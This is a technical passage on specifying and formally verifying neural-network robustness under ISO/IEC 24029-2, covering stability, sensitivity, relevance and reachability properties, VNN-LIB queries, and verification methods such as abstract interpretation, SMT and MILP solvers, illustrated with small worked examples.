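Once a developer has listed the perturbations, someone has to decide how the network's output may respond to them. A face detector should still find the face in dim light, but a network that estimates an electric car's remaining range should give a lower figure in the cold. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes four kinds of property for stating these expectations and adds that others may emerge. Each has a criterion, the rule for judging whether the property holds.

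| Property | Question | What the criterion records | Verb in Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same? | The input and output values covered, and the stability expected | Shall |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary? | The domain and the limits on variation | Shall |
| Relevance | Which inputs matter most? | The domain and the expected results, or at least a method for evaluating the results | Should |
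| Reachability | Where can a series of decisions lead? | The initial states | Can |

A criterion applies to a whole domain. A network that labels all 10,000 images in a test set correctly may still fail a stability criterion, because the criterion also covers images in the domain that nobody collected. In the original proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC already aimed to have properties proved "on whole domains and not just isolated inputs". When conditions change, an assessor using statistics measures performance again, whereas one using a proof, as ISO/IEC explains in Part 1, checks whether the new conditions still lie inside the domain where the property is provable.

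Part 2 states the four properties in words. The formulas below are ordinary mathematical versions of them, where f is the network and D is the domain.

### Stability

For a classifier, stability means that one decision holds throughout the domain:

label(x) = c for every x in D

Here c is the expected label. For a network whose output is a number, the output must stay within some distance of an expected value. In both cases the developer needs to know roughly what the answer should be, so ISO/IEC recommends stability for decisions such as classification, and for domains where similar inputs should get similar answers. It advises against using stability to assess a chaotic system, where tiny differences in the input should lead to very different outcomes. A developer can still use it there to compare two networks.

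The closed form of a stability property is a yes-or-no question about whether the variation is below a given limit. For the toy image classifier in the first section, one such question is whether the label stays "car" when each pixel changes by at most 0.01, and the answer is yes.

The open form asks for the largest stable domain, which Part 1 calls the maximum stable space. If the domain has to be a ball around one image, the answer is a single number. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, give the formula under the name pointwise robustness:

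rho(f, x) = inf { epsilon ≥ 0 : some x' in the ball of radius epsilon has a different label from x }

"Inf" is the lower limit of the set, here the radius at which failures begin. For the toy image it is 0.02, the limit from the first section.

The largest stable region can be much bigger if it need not be a ball. The toy classifier outputs "car" whenever the top pixels are brighter in total than the bottom ones, so brightening the top or darkening the bottom never changes a "car" output. If each pixel can move by just under 0.02 towards the other class and by any amount in the opposite direction, the stable region has about 24,000 times the volume of the ball. The largest stable domain is therefore not well defined until someone specifies the permitted shapes.

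*Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) presents MaRVeL, one of the tools that search for such lopsided regions. Its regions were 5.1 times larger than those from earlier methods. On a two-dimensional dataset, where the best possible result could be computed, its regions reached 93 per cent of the optimal average diameter, against 26 per cent for earlier methods. But MaRVeL took about 20 times as long to run, mostly because it relies on a more accurate verifier.

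### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. A criterion usually sets an upper limit, tau:

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ tau for every x and x' in D

Suppose the car's thermometer can be wrong by one degree. The developer could define the domain as every situation in which the battery is 60 per cent full and the temperature is between 9 and 11 degrees, and require that the estimated range vary by at most 5 kilometres. ISO/IEC considers sensitivity especially suitable for tasks like this one, where the output is a number.

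For such tasks, sensitivity and the closed form of stability are almost the same, since both limit variation. They differ mainly in purpose, because a developer can also use sensitivity to find out which inputs cause the variation and compare the result with what is already known about the system. This comparison matters because a network that made no use of the thermometer reading would easily meet the 5-kilometre limit. To catch such a network, the developer would have to add a lower limit on variation, such as requiring the estimate to fall by at least 40 kilometres between 20 degrees and minus 10.

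A note in Part 2 contradicts the definition of sensitivity directly above it. In the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC explained sensitivity as responding to change when the change is informative. According to the published note, a *more* sensitive network is *less* likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative. This is almost certainly an editing mistake.

### Relevance

A relevance property concerns the reasons for an output. The developer ranks the inputs by how much they ought to matter, and the assessor checks whether the network's ranking agrees. If r_i(x) is the impact of input i on the output, the property is

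r_i(x) ≥ r_j(x) for every x in D, whenever input i ought to matter at least as much as input j

In ISO/IEC's examples, the most relevant pixels for identifying a vehicle might be those showing its wheels, and an overheating alarm might be an acceptable reason to predict engine failure. Part 2 recommends relevance for tasks that a person could also do, because a person can then judge whether the network's correct answers are based on appropriate inputs.

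The formula needs a way of measuring impact, and different measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose a network scores the risk of engine failure as 2 × temperature + vibration, and that in the domain temperature varies from 0 to 0.1 and vibration from 0 to 1. Per unit of change, temperature affects the score twice as much as vibration. Over the whole domain, though, temperature can change the score by only 0.2, while vibration can change it by 1. Part 2 asks for the method of evaluation only if the developer can't define the expected results in advance, but it would be safer to record it every time.

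ISO/IEC concedes that experts may disagree about relevance, and that two networks with very different rankings can both be acceptable. It recommends that a protocol for comparing networks include a way to settle conflicts, such as a vote. Once people have judged a result, developers can turn the judgement into a requirement for automatic tests. These tests are repeatable, but they still depend on the original judgement.

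### Reachability

The other properties concern one output at a time. Reachability concerns a network that acts repeatedly, where each action affects the next input. It requires a model of the environment, g, that gives the next state s from the current state and the network's action:

s_(t+1) = g(s_t, f(s_t))

The property may require that, from any initial state in the chosen set, no state s_t reached within a given number of steps is a failure state. It may instead require the system to reach a goal state. If the environment is random, the criterion concerns the probability of reaching the failure or goal states.

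Checking each output separately isn't enough for a lane-keeping network, because small errors can add up. Suppose a sensitivity limit allows each steering error to move the car by up to 2 centimetres. If every error is the full 2 centimetres towards the edge of the road, a car that starts 1 metre away reaches the edge after 50 steps. Only an analysis of the whole control loop would show whether the network corrects its errors or repeats them.

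Reachability also has an open form, in which a formal method finds all the initial states from which the system stays safe. In both forms, the proof is about the model g, so it does not account for crosswinds if g leaves them out.

### The same words in Part 3

The draft of Part 3 also uses all four terms, but ISO/IEC notes in it that the concepts only partly match those in Part 2 because statistical methods use them differently.

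The change to the definition of sensitivity is the most likely to cause mistakes. In Part 2, a highly sensitive network is one whose output varies a lot. The draft of Part 3 describes sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood, or as the variation of the model's confidence. Under the first description, high sensitivity means that the output varies little. Without further explanation, "high sensitivity" in a test report could therefore mean that the output varies a lot or that it varies little.

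Stability changes less from Part 2 to the draft of Part 3. Part 2 treats it as an extent, while the draft treats it as an ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations. The draft turns relevance into an analysis of one input at a time, and ISO/IEC warns that generalising from such analyses amplifies the bias of the person who interprets them. The draft also turns reachability into a version of stability or sensitivity measured on sequences of inputs, and testers can miss some sequences that lead to failure.

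Part 3 lists Part 2 among its normative references, but its definitions clause adopts terms only from two other standards and adds its own definition of stability. An assessor using both parts should therefore state the formula for stability as well as the term.

### Local and global properties

A local property concerns the inputs near one example. The rotated car that ISO/IEC uses in Part 2 is a case of this:

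label(rotate(x, a)) = car for every angle a from −5 to 5

A proof covers every angle in that range, but only for one photograph. If an assessor proves the property for 92 of 100 test photographs, the 92 per cent measures how often the proof succeeds and does not guarantee that the property holds for a photograph outside the test set.

Local properties are more common than global ones because they are easier to specify. Ducoffe (2025), in *Tech Session ANITI DECOMON*, gives the usual rationale that human decisions are locally stable, so a model's should be too. The developer can take an example of a car and assume that it remains a car after small changes, without having to define what a car is.

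A global property covers every input in the domain. Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition, but a common version is

if |x_i − x'_i| ≤ epsilon for every i, then |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ delta, for every x and x' in D

This works for numerical outputs, including a classifier's scores, but generally fails for labels. Somewhere between the toy images labelled "car" and those labelled "airplane", two almost identical images get different labels. Training cannot prevent this unless the network gives every image the same label.

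One solution, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Leino and co-authors, is to let the classifier refuse to answer near the boundary. The toy classifier could refuse whenever the totals for the top and bottom pixels differ by 0.02 or less. Any image labelled "car" would then differ from any image labelled "airplane" by more than 0.01 in at least one pixel, so the classifier would be globally robust for changes of up to 0.01. However, a classifier that always refused to answer would also be globally robust.

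Global properties are most useful when the inputs have a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Urban recounts in *Formal Verification of Machine Learning* that engineers designed this family of systems by computing a strategy they could store as a numeric table. The table was very large, so researchers compressed it into neural networks. Each network takes five numbers and advises the aircraft whether and how to turn.

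The MathWorks tutorial *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives the range of each input. The distance to the other aircraft is at most 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), two angles describe that aircraft's position and heading, and the remaining inputs are the speeds of the two aircraft. An engineer can therefore cover a whole class of encounters with one rule, such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching".

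The tutorial also shows how hard it is to cover a whole domain, even with five inputs. MathWorks divided each input's range into 12 equal parts, which gives 12^5 = 248,832 boxes, and checked whether one of the networks gives the same advice throughout each box as at its centre. The program proved this for 88,334 boxes (35.5 per cent) and left the rest undecided. The advice in every proved box was "clear of conflict", so the result covers no situation in which the network tells the aircraft to turn.

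The 35.5 per cent is a share of the domain's volume, not of actual flights. Smaller boxes would raise it, but doubling the number of divisions of each input would multiply the number of boxes by 32. Some boxes would always remain unproven, because the advice has to change somewhere. MathWorks also compared the network's output in each box with the network's own output at the centre, so a network that gave the same wrong advice throughout a box would pass.

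Proofs for separate boxes also don't prove global stability, because two nearly identical encounters can fall in different boxes. MathWorks therefore repeated the analysis of the scores on 32 overlapping grids. It calculated that no score could vary by more than about 205,590 within a box, and noted that whether this is small enough depends on the requirements. Under Part 2, this is a measurement but not yet a criterion, because no limit has been set.

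### Writing a property in VNN-LIB

To check such a property, a practitioner usually gives the verifier two files. The first contains the trained network in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, and the second contains a query in VNN-LIB, a language for stating properties of networks. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced version 2.0 on 14 December 2025. That version was still the latest in May 2026, when *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out its theory.

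A query asks whether any input exists that satisfies all of its conditions. To prove a property, the practitioner therefore describes a counterexample and hopes that none exists. After a line that gives the version, a query for the toy image and a radius of 0.01 could look like this:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [4])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.51) (<= X[0] 0.53)))
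(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.52) (<= X[1] 0.54)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.48) (<= X[2] 0.50)))
(assert (and (>= X[3] 0.47) (<= X[3] 0.49)))

(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The first block declares a network with four inputs and two outputs. The next four lines confine each pixel to within 0.01 of its original brightness. The last line requires "airplane" (Y[1]) to score at least as high as "car" (Y[0]). If a verifier finds the query unsatisfiable, no image meets all these conditions and the label is stable. With a radius of 0.03, the verifier could return the altered image from the first section as a counterexample.

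The word "real" allows the verifier to treat the numbers as exact, although computers round them. Roy and colleagues warn that a result obtained this way may not hold for the network as it actually runs. A practitioner can instead specify the number format that the network uses, but many existing verifiers handle only exact numbers.

Real queries are much longer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a ball around it takes 301,056 comparisons. One high-level property can also require many queries. *Verifying a specification*, the manual for the more readable specification language Vehicle, describes how a program can generate these queries and combine the answers.

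The match between VNN-LIB and Part 2 is closest for stability and sensitivity:

- **Stability:** One query can state the closed form. The open form takes a series of queries, because each has a yes-or-no answer. For the toy image, a verifier would refute a radius of 0.025, prove 0.0175 and refute 0.02125, gradually closing in on 0.02.
- **Sensitivity:** Version 2.0 allows a query to declare two copies of the same network, require that their inputs be close and ask whether their outputs can differ by more than tau. Version 1.0 allowed only one network, so practitioners had to merge copies into a new file, which was then no longer the file they would deploy.
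- **Relevance:** The language has arithmetic and comparisons but no measure of an input's impact. A practitioner can fix the pixels of the car, let the background vary and ask whether the label changes. This tests whether the background matters for one image, but it doesn't rank the inputs.
- **Reachability:** A query could declare one copy of the network for each step and link them with equations. The language has only addition, subtraction and multiplication for this, whereas a turning aircraft requires sines and cosines. It also has no probabilities, so it can't state Part 2's criterion for a random environment.

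A query file records the domain, the outputs and the expected property, which is most of what Part 2 requires for a stability criterion. Running the same file on two networks also keeps the domain and objective the same, as Part 2 requires for a comparison. The file doesn't identify the network, so an assessor has to archive the ONNX file with it. Roy and colleagues also recommend recording the versions of both formats. They define the meaning of VNN-LIB 2.0 in exact mathematical terms, but ONNX still has no such definition. A working group has been developing one for part of ONNX since 2024 but has announced no release date.

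### The specification problem

A precise query can still state the wrong property, and the right one may be hard to define. Lecture notes from École Polytechnique give the example of specifying mathematically that a network must recognise a stop sign. People use neural networks for such tasks largely because nobody can write down the rule that a proof would require.

The maximum-norm ball is a stand-in for the set of images that look the same to a person. It leaves out some harmless changes, such as a small rotation, and can include changes that alter the correct answer. Suppose that a hairline fracture shows up on an X-ray as a line 3 grey levels darker than the bone around it. A ball with a radius of 4 grey levels around that X-ray then contains an image without the fracture. A network proved stable over the ball must give both images the same diagnosis, so it either misses the fracture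 or reports one that isn't there.

A network that labels every image "airplane" is perfectly stable but has no skill. MathWorks therefore calls a network robust only if it is both stable and correct, which requires comparing its output with the true answer. The constant network then fails on every car but still passes on every airplane. If a tenth of the test images show airplanes, it is provably robust on that tenth. An assessor should therefore count the images for which the network is both correct and proved stable, and report the result for each class.

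Some researchers have replaced the ball with changes that people can name. Wang and colleagues review work on these semantic perturbations, such as rotation, scaling, brightness and contrast, including a suggestion that developers with limited resources should concentrate on the changes that matter for a specific risk. A uniform change in brightness needs only one number, b:

label(x + b) = label(x) for every b between −B and B

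The toy classifier does far better on this property than on the ball. Brightening all four pixels equally leaves the difference between top and bottom unchanged, so the label stays the same for any uniform increase up to 0.47, where the brightest pixel reaches white. Turning the image upside down changes the label. These results are more informative to a camera manufacturer than a radius of 0.02. But they require a formula for each change, and there is no simple formula for an ageing face or a muddy road sign.

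A generative model, a network that produces images, can replace the missing formula. If G turns a description a (such as the angle of the head) and some random variation z into an image, the property becomes

label(G(a, z)) = face for every a in A and every z in Z

The developer bounds a few meaningful numbers instead of thousands of pixels. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can declare both networks and link the output of one to the input of the other. The proof then covers exactly the images that G can produce. A generator trained on photographs of bareheaded people might never produce the shadow of a hat brim, and the proof would then not cover the failure that the passport company found at its gates.

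## How formal methods prove or refute a property

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property. Part 2 describes the classical approach in three steps. An engineer builds a mathematical model of everything the system can do, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

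Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof may cover infinitely many inputs, so nobody can check it that way, and its value depends on the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. A program that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound but useless, while one that reported "proved" after a thousand successful random trials would be unsound.

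In Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021) describes formal methods as relying on a "sound formal proof" but does not require completeness. It accepts that approximations are usually necessary because networks have so many inputs and weights.

Part 2 lists the methods under five headings and covers them all in about two pages, so most of the detail has to come from research. The table splits solvers into the two main kinds, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP).

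| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Sound | Complete | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | Network, region of inputs, property | Proof or counterexample | Yes | Yes, for piecewise linear networks | Exponential in the worst case |
| MILP solver | The same | The lowest possible output and an input that produces it | Yes | Yes, for piecewise linear networks | Exponential in the worst case, but usually lower than SMT |
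| Abstract interpretation | The same | Proof or no answer | Yes | No | From a few runs of the network upwards |
| Reachability analysis, deterministic | Also a model of the environment and the initial states | A set that contains every reachable state | Yes | Usually not | Grows with the number of steps |
| Reachability analysis, non-deterministic | Also the possible disturbances or their probabilities | A set of states, or a limit on the probability of failure | Yes, if every limit errs on the safe side | Usually not | Higher, because each state has many successors |
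| Model checking | A model with finitely many states, and a property | Proof or a path to failure | Yes, for the model | Yes, for the model | Grows with the number of states |

### A network with two inputs

The toy image classifier in the first section needed only one line of arithmetic, because its two units compute the same difference with opposite signs. The following network is almost as small, but its units depend on the inputs in different ways:

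h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

The network passes if y exceeds 0.5. At the point (1, 0.5), h1 is 1.5 and h2 is 0.5, so y is 1 and the network passes. The property is that it also passes for every input in a ball of radius r around this point, where x1 and x2 may each change by up to r.

### Abstract interpretation

In abstract interpretation, a verifier replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it, then calculates how each layer transforms that shape. The method is sound because if every output in the final shape satisfies the property, so does every output the network can produce. However, it is incomplete because the final shape can be larger than the exact set of outputs, so a failing value in it may be one the network can't produce.

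Researchers call a family of such shapes an abstract domain, a term unrelated to the domain of a network in the ISO/IEC series.

The simplest shape is an interval for each number. With a radius of 0.2, x1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.7, so:

- x1 + x2 lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and so does h1.
- x1 − x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and so does h2.
- y lies between 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8.

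Since 0.2 is below 0.5, the result is inconclusive. But y can't be as low as 0.2, because h1 is 1.1 only when x1 is 0.8, and h2 is 0.9 only when x1 is 1.2. Interval arithmetic doesn't record that both units receive the same x1.

A more precise verifier keeps the linear expressions. Both sums are positive throughout the ball, so both units are on, and

y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2

Because x2 is at least 0.3, y is at least 0.6. This proves the property and also shows that x1 has no effect on the output anywhere in the ball.

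With a radius of 0.3, x2 can fall to 0.2. The input (1, 0.2) gives h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 0.8, so y is 0.4 and the property is false. For every r below 0.25, both units stay on and the lowest y in the ball is 1 − 2r. The property holds for exactly those radii. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of only 1 − 4r, so it proves the property only for radii below 0.125.

Wang and colleagues distinguish three radii. An incomplete verifier gives a certified lower bound (here 0.125), a successful attack gives an upper bound (0.3, from the counterexample), and the exact value (0.25) lies between them. Contrary to what Wang and colleagues state, not every perturbation at or beyond the upper bound changes the result. The input (1, 0.8) is just as far from the original point as the counterexample, and it passes easily with y = 1.6.

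When a ReLU is undecided, meaning that its input can be either positive or negative, no single linear expression describes it. With a radius of 0.3, x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so h2 is undecided. The usual solution is to enclose the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. If its input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), then its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

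The last condition sets the upper bound as the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. For h2 it gives h2 ≤ (11/12) × (x1 − x2 + 0.1), which leads to y ≥ 0.35. The true minimum of y is 0.4, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.2. The gap of 0.05 is small, but it can grow in a deep network because there are many undecided units and the error in one layer widens the ranges in the next.

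Part 2 mentions several methods of bounding piecewise linear networks, including Fast-Lin and CROWN, which propagate linear limits of this kind, and Fast-Lip, which bounds how fast the output can change. Fast-Lip's idea works well on the two-input network, where changing both inputs by up to r never moves y by more than 2r, whichever units are on. Since y starts at 1, the network passes for every radius below 0.25, which happens to be the exact answer.

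More precise methods take longer. Interval arithmetic takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network, while tracking linear expressions back to the input takes longer with every extra layer. Even if a method is sound, a program that implements it may not be, because ordinary rounding could turn a narrow failure into a false proof. To prevent this, a carefully written verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

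### Solvers

Solvers avoid the approximation by treating each ReLU as a choice between two cases. For h2, the choice is

(x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and h2 = x1 − x2) or (x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)

An SMT solver receives these statements for all the units, the limits on the inputs, and the opposite of the property, here y ≤ 0.5. It looks for values that satisfy all of them. One part of the program picks a case for each ReLU, and another checks whether the resulting inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, the program records which choices were incompatible so that it doesn't try them together again.

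With a radius of 0.2, h1 can't be off because x1 + x2 is at least 1.1, and h2 can't be off because x1 is at least 0.8 and x2 is at most 0.7. With both units on, y ≤ 0.5 requires x2 ≤ 0.25, but x2 is at least 0.3. There is therefore no counterexample, and the property is proved. With a radius of 0.3, the solver would find values that satisfy all the constraints, and these values would be a counterexample.

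A MILP solver works with inequalities in which some variables have to be whole numbers. For an undecided ReLU with input z between l and u, a switch called a takes the value 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u × a
- h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth lines force h to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third lines force h to equal 0. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. A ReLU that is always on or always off over the region needs no switch, so tighter limits on the units make the problem smaller.

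The solver then minimises y. With a radius of 0.2 it returns 0.6, which proves the property with a margin of 0.1 above the threshold. With a radius of 0.3 it returns 0.4 and an input that produces it.

Wang and colleagues report that MILP methods are faster and scale better than SMT methods, but that both are practical for exact answers only on small networks. MILP also mostly requires a piecewise linear network, since no finite set of linear inequalities and switches exactly reproduces a smooth curve such as a sigmoid. Researchers are still trying other solvers. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses solvers that search for the lowest-energy arrangement of many two-valued variables.

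### Splitting on an undecided ReLU

MILP solvers first solve an easier problem, in which each switch may take any value between 0 and 1. For the two-input network with a radius of 0.3, the lowest y is then 0.35. The solver reaches it at the input (0.7, 0.2) by setting a to 0.5 and h2 to 0.55. A real ReLU is either on or off, and at that input h2 is 0.5. But 0.35 is still a valid lower limit, because allowing extra values cannot raise the minimum. This relaxed problem describes the same triangle as before.

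The limit is below 0.5, so it proves nothing, and the solver splits the problem in two:

- **h2 is off.** Then x1 ≤ x2, and y = x1 + x2. Both inputs are at least 0.7, so y is at least 1.4 and this half is safe.
- **h2 is on.** Then y = 2 × x2, which falls to 0.4 when x2 is 0.2. This half contains the counterexample.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a limit for a region, discards the region if the limit proves the property there, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process on both halves. Branch and bound can also prove the property for the whole region. Suppose the network passed whenever y exceeded 0.38. The triangle's limit of 0.35 would still be inconclusive, but after the split the limits would be 1.4 and 0.4, which prove the property because both are above 0.38.

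A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. With a radius of 0.2, interval arithmetic fails because it treats x1 as two unrelated numbers. If the verifier cuts the range of x1 into five equal strips, x1 can vary by only 0.08 within each strip, and interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0.52 in all of them, which completes the proof. Cutting the range of x2 instead never helps, however thin the strips, because the lowest strip still has a limit of at most 0.2. Splitting inputs suits the five-input ACAS Xu networks much better than image networks, because images have too many pixels to divide.

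The number of cases can double with every undecided ReLU. Good limits matter mainly because they let the verifier discard most of these cases in large groups. Even a complete verifier returns an inconclusive answer if it runs out of time.

### Reluplex and the difficulty of exact verification

Wang and colleagues credit Katz and co-authors (2017) with the pioneering work on exact verification, a solver called Reluplex. The name combines ReLU with simplex, a classic method for solving linear inequalities by adjusting a few variables at a time.

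Reluplex stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. Suppose it is searching for a failure in the two-input network with a radius of 0.3. It could start at (1, 0.5) with h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 1, which gives y = 0.5, low enough for a failure. But h2 should be 0.5, and correcting it raises y to 1. The solver then has to adjust the inputs and might reach (1, 0.25), where h2 is correct and y is 0.5. The network fails there because y doesn't exceed the threshold. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it repeatedly, so many ReLUs never need to be split.

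Katz and co-authors tried Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which gives up to 2^300 (about 10^90) patterns of on and off, too many to check one at a time. In later work they found that defining properties carefully and running parts of the search in parallel could greatly improve efficiency. They also built a successor, Marabou, which handles any piecewise linear activation function and convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

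They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest in the class. A counterexample is quick to check, so the search for one belongs to NP. To see why it is among the hardest, consider a puzzle with switches A, B and C, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and rules such as "A is on, or B is on, or C is off". A network can give this rule a score of

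1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The score is 1 if the switches satisfy the rule and 0 if they don't. The network adds up the scores for all the rules. Since its inputs can also be fractions, it then subtracts a penalty for each switch, such as A − ReLU(2A − 1) for switch A. The penalty is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total reaches the number of rules only if every switch is fully on or off and the switches satisfy every rule.

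The property "the total stays below the number of rules for all inputs between 0 and 1" is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution. Because these puzzles are NP-complete, the verifier would also provide a fast method for every other problem in NP, including many in scheduling and routing. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

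This result concerns the worst case. Networks trained to recognise cars don't normally encode hard puzzles, and in a small enough ball most of their units are always on or always off. The two-input network has no undecided units at a radius of 0.2 and one at 0.3. The difficulty of a query therefore depends on the region and the weights as well as the size of the network. An annual competition between verifiers shows what is feasible in practice.

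### Reachability analysis

Researchers often use "reachability analysis" to mean calculating all the outputs a network can produce in a single run. Part 2 uses "reachability" for a multi-step property, which requires the verifier to carry a set of states through the network and the environment model many times.

Suppose s is a car's distance in metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and a small network steers by

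f(s) = 0.5 × ReLU(−s) − 0.5 × ReLU(s)

A car starts up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and the edge of the lane is 2 metres from the centre. The environment model is s_next = s + f(s), where s is the car's position relative to the centre and f(s) is the network's steering output. The network always steers halfway back to the centre, so the distance halves at each step.

Interval arithmetic gives a steering movement of up to 0.5 metres either way and adds this to the starting range. The calculated range extends to 1.5 metres from the centre after one step and to 2.25 metres after two steps, which is beyond the edge. The car is safe, but the calculated range keeps growing because the verifier treats the position and the steering as unrelated.

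If the verifier tracks the expressions, it derives s_next = 0.5 × s, so the car is within 0.5 metres after one step. This range lies inside the starting range, so the same argument applies at every later step and the car never leaves its lane. This proof covers an unlimited time, whereas calculating fifty steps would cover only those fifty.

The choice of shape again matters in real systems. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) cites several papers on star sets, which describe a shape by its centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far it extends along them. A verifier can split a star set in two at an undecided ReLU and represent both pieces exactly, but the number of pieces can grow quickly.

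When the environment is unpredictable, the result depends on what the engineer knows about it. The heading in Part 2 refers to "non-deterministic" environments, but the passage on reachability refers to stochastic ones. Many computer scientists call an environment non-deterministic when several things can happen and nobody has assigned them probabilities, and stochastic when the probabilities are known.

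If gusts can push the car by up to 0.1 metres per step and nothing else is known about them, a verifier can still calculate the worst case. The car stays safe even if every gust blows in the same direction. It is within 0.6 metres of the centre after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three, and this bound approaches 0.2.

If the engineer knows the probabilities, the verifier can calculate the chance of failure. Let p_k(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure state. For any other state, p_0(s) is 0 and

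p_k(s) = the sum, over every possible next state s', of P(s' | s, f(s)) × p_(k−1)(s')

Here P is the probability of moving to s' when the network acts in state s. Suppose a second car is either near the centre of the road, near the edge or off the road. At each step, a car near the centre has a 10 per cent chance of moving near the edge and otherwise stays where it is. A car near the edge has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the road and otherwise returns to the centre. If the car starts near the centre, its probability of leaving the road is 1 per cent within two steps, 1.9 per cent within three and 2.8 per cent within four.

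Each of the three states represents many positions, so the result is a safe upper limit only if the engineer used the worst probabilities for any position in each state. If the 10 per cent is an average, a car very close to the edge could be in much more danger than calculated.

### Model checking

Part 2 defines model checking as the "formal expression of a theory", which is closer to a definition of a model and looks like another editing mistake. The term normally means using a program to explore all the states of a model, usually a finite one, to determine whether the model satisfies a property. The property can concern the order of events, for example that a car never leaves the road, or that whenever it is near the edge it eventually returns to the centre.

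A model checker would refute the claim that the three-state car never leaves the road, and return the path from the centre to the edge and off the road. The path is more useful to an engineer than the bad state alone because it shows how the system got there. The search is sound and complete for a finite model.

The main difficulty is that each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of states. Eight quantities with 100 possible values each give 10^16 states. Engineers can reduce the number by treating groups of similar states as one, but the result then depends on whether the grouping preserved every dangerous path.

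### Architectures and data covered by Part 2

ISO/IEC states that formal methods can have trouble with scale but apply to all types of neural networks, which is true only in a broad sense. The exact solvers above need piecewise linear or binary networks. Abstract interpretation can handle almost any network for which someone can calculate valid bounds, though the bounds may be too loose to prove much. Part 2 discusses four architectures in detail and states that the list is not exhaustive.

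| Architecture | Main feature | Methods that Part 2 describes |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | Uses ReLU and similar functions | Conversion into linear classifiers, SMT, MILP, Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip, CROWN |
| Binarized | Each unit's output has only two possible values | Boolean satisfiability, integer linear programming |
| Recurrent | Keeps an internal state while reading a sequence | Model checking of a simpler imitation, abstract interpretation |
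| Transformer | Combines information from all parts of the input | Analysis of one sub-layer at a time |

Piecewise linear networks can include convolutions, max pooling (which keeps the largest of several numbers) and batch normalisation (which rescales them). Converting such a network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers can help with relevance properties. With a radius of 0.3, the two-input network consists of two classifiers, y = 2 × x2 and y = x1 + x2. An assessor can see that x1 doesn't matter in the first classifier and matters as much as x2 in the second. A large network may have far too many classifiers to list.

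Binarized networks save memory and computing time, so they suit small devices. Their binary values also allow an exact translation into logic. For example, a unit that switches on when at least two of its three inputs are on becomes "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)", and a solver can then work on the formula for the whole network. Part 2 describes binarized networks inconsistently, because its definition refers to binary parameters but its explanation refers to binary activations, the values that pass between units. The translation needs binary activations, so a network with binary weights but non-binary activations could fit the definition without suiting the method.

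A recurrent network can have infinitely many internal states, which rules out an ordinary exhaustive search. ISO/IEC describes training a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, to imitate the network, and then applying model checking to the automaton. A proof about the automaton applies to the network only if the two agree on everything relevant, and imitating the network's behaviour on examples doesn't establish that, but developers can check a counterexample by running it on the real network. ISO/IEC also mentions abstract interpretation, which researchers have applied directly to recurrent networks that classify images, sound and motion-sensor data.

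Transformers are harder to bound because self-attention, their central operation, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if p and q can each range from 0 to 1, the tightest linear bounds on p × q are 0 and 0.5 when both equal 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. Self-attention also mixes information from every position in a sequence, so changing one word can affect the calculation for all the others. The method in Part 2 breaks each layer into linear steps, non-linear functions of one number, and self-attention operations, and analyses them separately.

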